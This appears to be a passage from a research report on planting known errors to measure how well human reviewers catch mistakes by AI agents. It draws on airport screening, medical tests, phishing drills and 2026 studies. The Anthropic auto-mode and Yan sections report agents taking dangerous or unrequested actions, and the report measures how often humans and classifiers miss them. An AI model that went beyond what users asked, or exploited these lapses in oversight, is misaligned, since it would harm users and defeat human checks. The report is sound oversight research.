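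Airports don't always have that much data. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the scores. Yet at this airport, a quarter of screeners were shown too few planted threats in the first half-year for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. In the eighth half-year, 82% were shown too few, partly because more of them were working part-time elsewhere, and nobody was shown the 728 needed for a reliability of 0.9.

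Reliability also depends on how much reviewers differ from each other, so 100 tests may not give 0.7 in an insurer's own queue. At an average hit rate of 80%, getting 0.7 from 100 tests implies that reviewers' true rates have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If the insurer's reviewers had a standard deviation of 3 points, 100 tests would give only 0.36, and it would take about 410 to reach 0.7. With 100 tests, the margin of error on each person's score would be no worse, but the true differences between reviewers would be smaller, so ranking them by score would mostly reflect chance. The insurer can estimate its own reliability after a few months by splitting each reviewer's tests into two groups, as the airport study did.

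### Why easy errors make scores useless

If one reviewer catches 85% of moderately hard errors and another catches 65%, the expected gap after 100 tests each is 20 catches, more than three times its standard error. If the same reviewers catch 99% and 97% of easy errors, the expected gap is two catches, about the size of its standard error. The weaker reviewer will then quite often tie or come out ahead, so 100 easy tests can't reliably show which reviewer is better.

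This ceiling effect appeared at the European airport as its average hit rate rose. Individual scores became more precise, because they vary less by chance when hit rates are near 100%. But the differences between screeners shrank faster, so the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the eighth.

Hofer and Schwaninger found a sharper contrast between cabin-baggage and hold-baggage screeners. The cabin-baggage screeners worked with a standard image library and caught nearly everything. Even with seven months of data, the correlation between their hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33. Correlations between successive months were somewhat higher, but never above 0.58. The 74 hold-baggage screeners had a harder library, and their odd-even correlation was already 0.70 after one month and more than 0.9 after six.

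The cabin figures understate reliability because each half of the data contains only half the tests. Correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula raises 0.33 to about 0.50, and 0.58 to about 0.73. The same correction raises the hold-baggage figure for a single month from 0.70 to 0.82, so scores from the harder library are still much more reliable. Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the gap. The hold-baggage system always showed a given bomb in the same bag and position, while the cabin system inserted threats into whichever bag was being screened, which added luck to every test. An approval queue that plants complete, prepared claims is closer to the hold-baggage system, so it may need fewer tests.

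High average hit rates are normal in airport screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* found a hit rate of 88% at the airport it studied and cites earlier figures of 80% to 90%. When the goal is to judge individuals, an average of 97% mostly means that the planted errors need replacing.

### Whether scores predict catching real errors

A perfectly reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fakes. To test validity, Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in covert tests using real prohibited items. The paper gives two figures for the number of covert tests (1,184 and 1,194) and two for the number of screeners (468 and 474). Its average of 2.53 tests per screener matches 1,184 tests of 468 screeners.

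Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. The odds of finding it were 46% higher for each standard deviation a screener scored above average on planted images. (The paper's text gives 48%, but the coefficient in its results works out to 46%.) Given the standard error, the true increase is probably between about 25% and 72%. If an average screener finds 79% of real items, one who scores a standard deviation higher would find roughly 85%, and one who scores a standard deviation lower would find about 72%.

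That difference is useful, but there are three cautions. Each screener's score was based on an average of 1,072 planted images, so a score from 100 tests would predict less well. The scores also included images that screeners saw up to six months after the covert test, as well as images from before it, so the study is better evidence that the two measures are correlated than that one predicts the other. And screeners did better on planted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener will catch 90% of real threats.

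Buser and colleagues report that an earlier comparison, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018), found a correlation of 0.31 between scores on planted images and covert tests in one set of data and none in another, and concluded that the validity of the scores was unclear.

The second result is only weak evidence that planted images don't work, because it comes from one data set and a handful of covert tests is a poor measure of one person's skill. If screeners averaged 2.5 covert tests each, as at the European airport, and their true detection rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with the covert results at only about 0.2. The European study could find a relationship because it pooled hundreds of screeners.

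An insurer can run a similar check by having a second person re-examine ordinary payments without knowing the first decision. If 2% of payments are wrong, the second person has to review 5,000 of them to find 100 real errors, which is so much work that the comparison makes sense only for the whole team. It is still worth doing at least once, because otherwise the insurer has no evidence that a team with a good score on planted errors also catches real ones. Even then, as Gan and Gan point out, the evidence covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

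### A busy queue and a quiet one

The insurance reviewer checks 200 payments a day, so a seeding rate of 2% produces four seeded failures a day and 100 in 25 working days. The insurer can therefore score each reviewer individually every month or two and collect the 400 tests needed for serious decisions in about five months.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts human review of flagged AI activity at Anthropic at about 50 cases a week. If 2% of cases are seeded, a team with that workload meets one seeded failure a week and needs about two years to reach 100. If five people share the work equally, each needs about ten years. The doctors in Hunter and colleagues' example, who would meet one planted error in every thousand replies, would each need about 2,000 working days to reach 100. A drill that rare can show that a particular doctor accepted a particular piece of bad advice, but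 it can't produce a score.

The results can be pooled across a team. If the quiet team catches 80 of 100 seeded failures, the margin of error is about the same as for one person with 100 tests. A 4% seeding rate would supply those 100 tests in a year. But the average can hide differences between reviewers. Four who catch 90% and a fifth who catches 40% also average 80%. A pooled score can therefore justify changing the team's tools, training or workload, but not singling anyone out.

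A pooled score is sometimes the better measure anyway. Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, criticise a US test for people who read cervical smears under a microscope because it examines them alone, although in most laboratories they can ask a colleague about a doubtful slide. Testing the whole laboratory would also show whether its quality checks work. The same argument applies to any review team whose members routinely consult each other.

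The other answer is to test people outside live work, where 100 cases take a day or two instead of two years. There is some evidence from airports and hospitals that such sessions can predict performance on the job. Mitroff and colleagues gave US airport screeners 72 simulated bags on a tablet, and the screeners who did better were also faster and more accurate at the real checkpoint. In a poster on the same work, Mitroff and colleagues (2017) declared that two of the three researchers co-owned a company that assesses aviation security performance.

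Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues a set of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared 447 readers' test scores with three years of their real results. Readers who detected many cancers in real life had higher test scores than readers who detected few cancers and recalled many healthy women. Readers fell into four groups by real-life performance, and the published statistics imply that a reader's group accounted for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. This suggests that the test measures something relevant, but the link is too weak to judge a reader by the test alone.

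The result of a short test also depends heavily on which cases it contains. The US smear test has ten slides. Birdsong and colleagues cite a workshop in which 67% of participants correctly identified one slide with a mild abnormality, while 92% and 94% identified two others with the same diagnosis. A test that included the first slide would therefore be harder than one that included either of the others. Missing one slide with a severe abnormality means failing, so a reader who spots 95% of such slides would fail about one time in ten if the test contained two.

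They recommend trying every slide on real test-takers first, because agreement among experts isn't enough. In one programme, 9% of conventional slides with a severe abnormality turned out to be unsuitable even though three experts had agreed on the diagnosis. That programme kept a slide only if at least 20 people had judged it and at least 90% had put it in the right broad category. Such slides are fair for a pass mark, but they produce a ceiling effect when used to rank people. In *Cytology Proficiency Test Results*, CMS, the US agency that oversees the smear test, reports that 91% of people passed at the first attempt in 2005 and 97.6% in 2023. Such a test may still identify a few very weak readers, but it can't separate the rest.

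If everyone on the quiet team reviewed the same 50 faulty and 50 clean cases in a practice session, their scores would at least not depend on who happened to get easier cases. The one live test a week would then gradually show whether the team as a whole performs as well in routine work.

### Choosing the seeding rate

Planting more errors provides more data, but it also weakens the prevalence effect, so the score measures how reviewers perform in a queue where errors are common. If the quiet team wanted 100 tests a year for each of its five members, one case in five would have to be fake.

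Lijo offers a simple model of why checking depends on the expected error rate. In the model, a worker checks each draft for as long as it seems worthwhile. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and let C be the extra minutes lost by missing an error instead of catching it. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts, q, exceeds κ ÷ C. Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ threshold), and the worker catches a share of errors equal to 1 − threshold ÷ q.

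Suppose the insurer's agent has improved until only 0.5% of its payments are wrong. Finding an error takes half a minute on average, and missing one adds an hour, so the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 60, or 0.83%. The model gives these results if reviewers know the overall error rate and treat planted errors like real ones.

| Seeding rate | Share of payments with an error | Checking time per payment | Errors caught |
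|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | None | 0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 18 seconds | 44% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 33 seconds | 67% |
| 4% | 4.5% | 51 seconds | 81% |

At a 4% seeding rate, the insurer would measure a hit rate of 81% among reviewers who would catch nothing if the seeding stopped. While the programme ran, the score would be accurate, because reviewers would also catch 81% of the real errors. The insurer would be wrong to assume that a score from one month of testing a year held for the other eleven, or to compare one team's score at 4% with another's at 1%.

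Real people won't follow the formula so closely. They have to guess the error rate from experience, and many check out of duty even when it isn't worth the effort. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, which checked more when told errors were more common, but switched between checking almost everything and almost nothing. The prevalence experiments are better evidence that people respond in the same direction.

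A rate of 1% to 4%, the range airports use, is a sensible place to start for a busy queue. If the insurer wants more data, it should usually collect scores for longer before considering planting more errors. It should keep the rate steady and record it beside every score. It can also measure how much the rate affects scores by randomly assigning five reviewers a rate of 1% and five others a rate of 4%. The first group would see about 50 seeded failures a week between them, so within six weeks the insurer would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as that between scores of 80% and 70%.

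## What seeded errors have shown about people who check AI

In 2026, several research teams published experiments that put known errors in front of people checking AI. The largest tested people who approve or reject a coding agent's commands one at a time, much as the insurance reviewer does with payments.

### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a model called a classifier decides instead, by sorting commands into acceptable and dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

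A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

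Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed level.

That steady rate suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise, so the fall probably came from the testers. They may have grown tired, or learned from dozens of harmless prompts that approving was safe. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the dangerous command.

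### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the rest.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier, the person or both blocked 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone blocked 89.0%, so in this test a person added 0.6 percentage points, or one extra catch for every 175 dangerous commands.

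Testers were also weakest on the commands the classifier missed. If their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands it allowed. They blocked 6, and chance alone would rarely produce so low a number. Some commands presumably appeared harmless, so both missed them. Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards will therefore tend to underestimate how much gets past both.

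These counts come from people who reviewed every command without a classifier's help. If a company placed a reviewer behind the classifier, that person would see far fewer dangerous commands (116 instead of 1,053 in this test), and the prevalence effect could cause them to miss a larger share of those. A reviewer who received only a few doubtful commands, with time to examine them, might do much better. Anthropic's experiment tested neither arrangement.

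### What one test per person can measure

The 13.6% catch rate is a precise measure of this group of testers, with a Wilson interval of about 12% to 16%. But the rate gives almost no information about any individual, because each tester scored either 0% or 100%. It would be about the same if every tester had a 13.6% chance of catching the command, or if about one in seven always caught such commands and the others never did.

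An insurer could copy the design cheaply but would need many reviewers to learn much from it. If 30 reviewers were each given one planted payment and 15 caught theirs, the team's true detection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell whether they couldn't recognise dangerous commands or were just very inclined to approve. If they rejected 0.5% of harmless prompts, their hit rate of 13.6% would give a d′ of 1.5, a moderate ability to tell harmless and dangerous commands apart. If they rejected 10%, d′ would be 0.2, which is close to guessing. Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. If the testers had a 3% false alarm rate, d′ would be about 0.8, but testers in a study may not behave like ordinary users.

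Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a separate evaluation of the classifier's false alarms, in which an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between 9% and 30%, which is compatible with the 11% of planted commands that the classifier missed later. Usually the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to.

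The setting could have raised or lowered the testers' score. People usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. But deleting files in a temporary environment wouldn't harm anything the testers owned, so some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway. It is also unclear how much they knew about such commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, while Willison's (2026) blog post of the same title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, preserves a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". Anthropic was promoting the feature that won the comparison, and its article doesn't list the dangerous commands.

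Anthropic examined real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

### Where checking breaks down

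A person who approves faulty work may have failed to look or may have looked in the wrong place, and a record of the miss doesn't show which. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded what people did before they accepted faulty work. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the supplied checks in another two, and code with a silent defect in the last two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

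Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) and missed the other 43. One participant never started the last task. The counts for each stage of their checking cover all 43 misses.

| What the participant did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
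| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent in general terms to check its work would expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

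Only six of the 43 misses look like rubber-stamping. In more than half, the participant made some effort, but it was unlikely to reveal the defect. More vigilance wouldn't have helped these people much, because they needed to know what to test. An insurer should expect that some reviewers who miss a planted error also didn't know what to test. For example, a reviewer might open every file and confirm the claimant's name, which would never reveal a lapsed policy.

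Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar problems with an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, and used the agent's own mistakes instead of planted ones. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent failed to find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer.

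The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gaps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can carry out one step of a sensible plan badly, and reviewers can't see that error in a summary of the plan.

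In the third study, the team compared the standard record of the agent's actions with a new display that included the checklist and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Going by the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%, only because people rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The new display seemed to help people find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 270, but with 12 participants that difference could easily be chance.

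### Doubting oneself instead of the machine

Even reviewers who can do the task well on their own may defer to the AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, but a randomised experiment with medical staff casts some doubt on how much this helps.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. An AI system recommended an answer for each sound. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Half of the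 participants gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation and could then revise it, while the others saw the recommendation first.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Because every recommendation in the last set was wrong and there were only two possible answers, 58% is also the share of AI errors they rejected, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's rejected 52%, compared with 65% for the others. The first group's initial answers were more accurate than their final ones and did not get significantly worse over the experiment, so some of them abandoned correct diagnoses after seeing the AI's recommendations.

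People also overruled the AI when it was right. One of the first ten recommendations was wrong, so the participants' accuracy of 81% implies that they rejected between 9% and 21% of the correct ones. They would have been more accurate on those ten if they had always agreed with the AI.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Participants' confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves first.

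Several features of the experiment limit this conclusion. All participants worked through the four sets in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed to the decline. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. The mismatch should have warned participants of a fault, but it may also have confused them. In practice, a clinician could normally also consult the patient and other test results.

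People in another experiment stuck more firmly to their first judgement. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score teaching videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons beside their own. The team had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Participants knew the AI could be wrong and had been told to verify it, but they didn't know about the planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the accurate ones.

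Dong and colleagues note that participants seldom changed their own scores, even after spotting an error. But someone who has already given a sound score has no reason to change it when the AI gives a bad one. The published percentages imply that people moved away from the right score and towards the planted error in only about 11 of 312 cases. Giving their own score first may have protected them, although the experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's score first.

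One plausible reason for the difference is that the medical participants had a strong claim of accuracy to weigh against their own opinion, while the video raters had a warning. An insurer that wants reviewers to decide before seeing the agent's draft should therefore test that rule before relying on it. It could have a random half of the team record their decisions first, and compare the two halves on the same seeded failures.

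### Confidence is a poor guide

After each task, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. For 34 of the 43 missed defects (79%), participants answered 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.1 after a miss and 4.3 after a catch. Participants then learned how their first three solutions had done. They caught more defects in the second round, but their average confidence after a miss was still 3.9.

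A better display can make people more confident in the wrong answers they accept. When participants in the third browser-agent study accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. These averages are rough because each group made only 11 such mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of green ticks reassured people even where a tick was wrong.

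By contrast, the medical participants who answered before seeing the AI became less confident, even though their unaided accuracy held steady. A manager who asks reviewers whether they feel sure of their decisions will therefore learn little about how many errors they miss.

In the programming study, asking people how thoroughly they had checked was slightly more useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.9 points higher for the one they caught. The rating was informative only when compared with the person's usual answer, because some people rate themselves as thorough no matter how carefully they check.

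### Comparing the catch rates

In Yan's (2026) experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people also approved an agent's actions one by one, which makes it a useful contrast with Anthropic's result. In one arm, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task required, taking about eight seconds per action on average.

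| Experiment | Items with an error | Errors caught | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: commands from a coding agent | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: silent defects in code | 33%, plus 33% with a visible failure | 39% | Not reported |
| Dong and colleagues: scores for teaching videos | 28% | 44% | 10% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: answers from a browser agent, third study | 50% | 54% | 4% |
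| Schlicker and colleagues: heart sounds, last set | 100% | 58% | No sound items |
| Yan: actions of a personal assistant | 39% | 60% | 6% |

The experiment with the rarest errors has by far the lowest catch rate, as the prevalence effect predicts. But the tasks, the people and the definition of a catch all differ, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity. One comparison within Yan's experiment runs counter to the prevalence effect. A second group supervised the same day of 18 actions, but a model approved eight harmless ones and passed on only the other ten. Seven of those ten went too far, so this group saw a much higher proportion of bad actions. It blocked 54% of the bad actions, slightly less than the group that saw all 18.

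How recently people saw an error may affect how well they check more than the overall error rate does. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Catch rates often vary more within an experiment than between experiments. Programmers caught the code that ignored refunds 75% of the time, but only 8% noticed code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Video raters caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. In Yan's experiment, 79% of people in the group that saw every action blocked a public post about the user's travels, while 12% blocked a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight.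 Many people would welcome that call, so approving it does not show inattention.

Time spent also explains little of the variation across experiments. Yan's participants caught more in eight seconds per action than the browser-agent participants did in about four minutes per answer. This is presumably because reviewers can see an unwanted purchase in the request, but have to retrace the research behind a price to find that it is wrong.

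### Why trained reviewers may differ

Across the experiments, people who had a clear chance to stop an AI error often let it through, even when they knew that someone was evaluating them or that the AI could be wrong. How often they did so depended heavily on the particular error. These patterns probably hold in an approval queue, but the percentages don't apply there.

Most participants were not doing their own job. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish, and the permission prompts interrupted it. A full-time reviewer has no other task, knows what a normal claim looks like and can learn from feedback on earlier tests. In the programming study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, which suggests that knowledge of the work matters. Experience with AI agents made no difference. With training and practice, airport screeners catch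 most planted threats, even though few bags contain one.

However, professional standing doesn't guarantee good checking. Schlicker and colleagues found that adjusting for work experience didn't change their results. A full-time reviewer also faces pressures that a short experiment can't reproduce. None of these studies followed people through months of ordinary work in which nearly every item was correct. In every experiment except Anthropic's, at least a quarter of the items contained errors, a far higher rate than in the insurer's queue.

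Training and practice should raise a full-time reviewer's hit rate, while the rarity of errors and fading manual skill should lower it, but no published experiment has measured the net effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. The insurer therefore can't assume that its reviewers catch either 14% or 60% of errors.

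## Responding to missed tests, and whether reviewers improve

People claim that seeded failures both measure how well reviewers catch errors and make reviewers better at catching them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. An insurer that finds its reviewers miss a fifth of the planted payments has learned something useful, even if nothing it does in response helps them improve. But if it relies on the tests to maintain reviewers' skill, it needs separate evidence that they do, and that evidence is mixed.

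### Artificial signals

The idea of planting errors to improve detection predates airport X-ray software. In 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and industrial inspectors more efficient. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, reviewed the early experiments and concluded that artificial signals generally improved monitoring. In her own experiment, people watched a display for a visual signal. When she made artificial signals more frequent as the session went on, the usual decline in detection disappeared. Making the real signals more frequent had the same effect.

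The exceptions matter when setting a seeding rate. In one experiment that Reece describes, a few artificial signals steadied performance, but a large number made the decline worse. Many of the early studies also used dummy signals that the watcher was supposed to ignore. Those may have helped by breaking the monotony, as a telephone call did in Mackworth's clock experiments. If so, planting payment errors would be an expensive way to get the same effect.

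Reece also recounts experiments in which Colquhoun and Baddeley gave people a pretest where either 18% or 2% of events were signals, then a longer session at one of the same two rates. People who had practised with frequent signals detected more in the later session. But detection fell most steeply over that session in the groups whose signal rate had changed since the pretest. A reviewer who goes from a practice session full of errors to a queue with few may therefore start well, then get worse at catching errors as they turn out to be rare.

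### Bursts of frequent errors

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts how Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of getting people to find more rare targets in 2007. The only one that worked was to interrupt long runs of searching, in which targets were rare and nobody gave feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and feedback followed each answer. Having people search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly, and adding common targets alongside the rare ones all failed.

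Caruso, Fox and colleagues explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that the bursts made people more willing to report a target, and that this willingness lasted into the next run of rare targets. Wolfe's team reported the same carry-over in newly trained airport screeners in 2013.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were less willing to report a target when targets were rare. This shift was larger by about one standard deviation in experiments that gave feedback after every item, which suggests that more feedback may not always be better. The estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is 0.1 to 1.9) and rests mostly on differences between experiments, which may have differed in other ways too.

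Their explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. In the bursts, people got feedback only while targets were common, so they came to expect targets more often. The insurer should therefore give feedback on planted errors and rejections in its approval queue, but not display "correct" every time a reviewer approves a sound payment.

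A burst for the insurance reviewer might be 20 prepared claims at the start of a shift, half of them faulty, with the correct answer shown after each. It would take ten minutes at half a minute per claim. Nobody has shown how long the benefit would last in this kind of work, so the insurer would have to compare hit rates on days with and without a burst.

It should also compare the burst with having a second person review each item. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (cases with a known answer) improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case. A second reader costs more per item, but this approach doesn't depend on changing anyone's expectations.

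### Rejecting too much after a test

Bursts also increased false alarms, and Hunter and colleagues worry that people who have just failed a drill will start rejecting good AI advice. More false alarms are a real drawback, but they can be worth accepting. In the invented example used earlier to explain signal detection, the more suspicious of two equally able reviewers caught six more faulty payments and needlessly rejected 42 more sound ones, or seven for each extra catch. If a second look takes five minutes, the insurer spends 35 minutes to stop one more bad payment, which is worthwhile if a typical bad payment is several hundred pounds.

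The calculation only works if the insurer knows the false alarm rate, so it should track rejections of clean items for a few weeks after each drill. If false alarms rise but reviewers don't catch more failures, the drill has only made them nervous.

### Faster feedback on the factory floor

The best result from ordinary work comes from a glass factory. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973) analysed ten months of records from a group of inspectors. After twelve weeks, the inspectors began getting faster feedback on their performance, and the share of faults they missed fell by half. Unlike the laboratory bursts, the faster feedback improved their ability to tell faulty items from sound ones. The study had no comparison group, so something else that changed around the same time could have contributed.

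The inspectors also caught a smaller share of faults when the incoming glass was better, apparently because they were trying to keep the share of faulty items leaving the line constant. Lijo's model of checking predicts this, because in it the share of items with a missed error stays at the threshold where checking stops being worthwhile, whatever share of incoming items is faulty. As the insurer's agent improves, reviewers who behave this way will check less carefully, and customers will see no fewer errors.

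Some airports have gone further and adapted training to the individual, using software that makes practice images harder as a screener improves. Researchers have also compared the same screeners' test results more than a year apart. These comparisons have the same weakness as the glass study, because screeners also gain experience on the job during that time. Rising scores on planted images aren't clear evidence of improvement either, since screeners may have become familiar with the image library.

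### What happened when companies planted phishing emails

Many organisations already run a version of seeded failures on their whole staff by sending fake scam emails. Anyone who clicks the link or enters a password sees a page explaining the mistake. Hunter and colleagues point to these phishing simulations as the closest existing practice to their drills. Several trials have involved thousands of people, with some randomly chosen to receive no training, a comparison that airports and factories lack.

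Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake emails. Half the employees, chosen at random, were assigned to training, which meant they saw a training page if they did something dangerous such as entering a password. This half did worse. They took a dangerous action on about 4.6% of emails (2,730 times), compared with 3.7% (2,155 times) for the half who were never shown the page.

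A follow-up questionnaire suggests why. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had blocked a real attack. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and not all of them remembered the page.

By contrast, Ho, Mirian and colleagues found a small benefit in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Four groups received different kinds of training after clicking, while a control group got an ordinary error page. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. For someone who gets one fake email a month, that is one click avoided in about five years. The email's content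 mattered far more, as the share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% across emails.

The 1.7-point average understates the effect on people who saw the training, because it includes people in those groups who never clicked. But more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than people who were given the same exercise but didn't finish it. Those who finished may simply have been more careful. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself helped, because people who finished a static page had no such advantage, but they leave the question open.

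A third trial tested which part of the practice is effective. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some who failed saw a training page. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in the control group who failed were never told.

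| After a first failure | Clicked on all three emails | Entered a password all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The percentages cover only people who failed at least once, so the last column compares a group of about ten people with groups of one and two. Still, the warning did at least as well as the training page, though it contained no lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. That is plausible, but the warning also included a threat and went to the person's manager, so fear of consequences may explain part of the benefit.

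If the benefit is mainly a reminder, it should fade. This could partly explain why training looked useful over six weeks and not over 15 months, when the tests were much further apart, though it wouldn't explain why the trained half did worse. The insurer's four planted errors a day would keep the reminder fresh, but a five-person team that gets one a week between them would have plenty of time to forget.

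The most recent large analysis, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), covers 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page itself raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that people become bolder when they make a mistake, read a page and suffer no harm.

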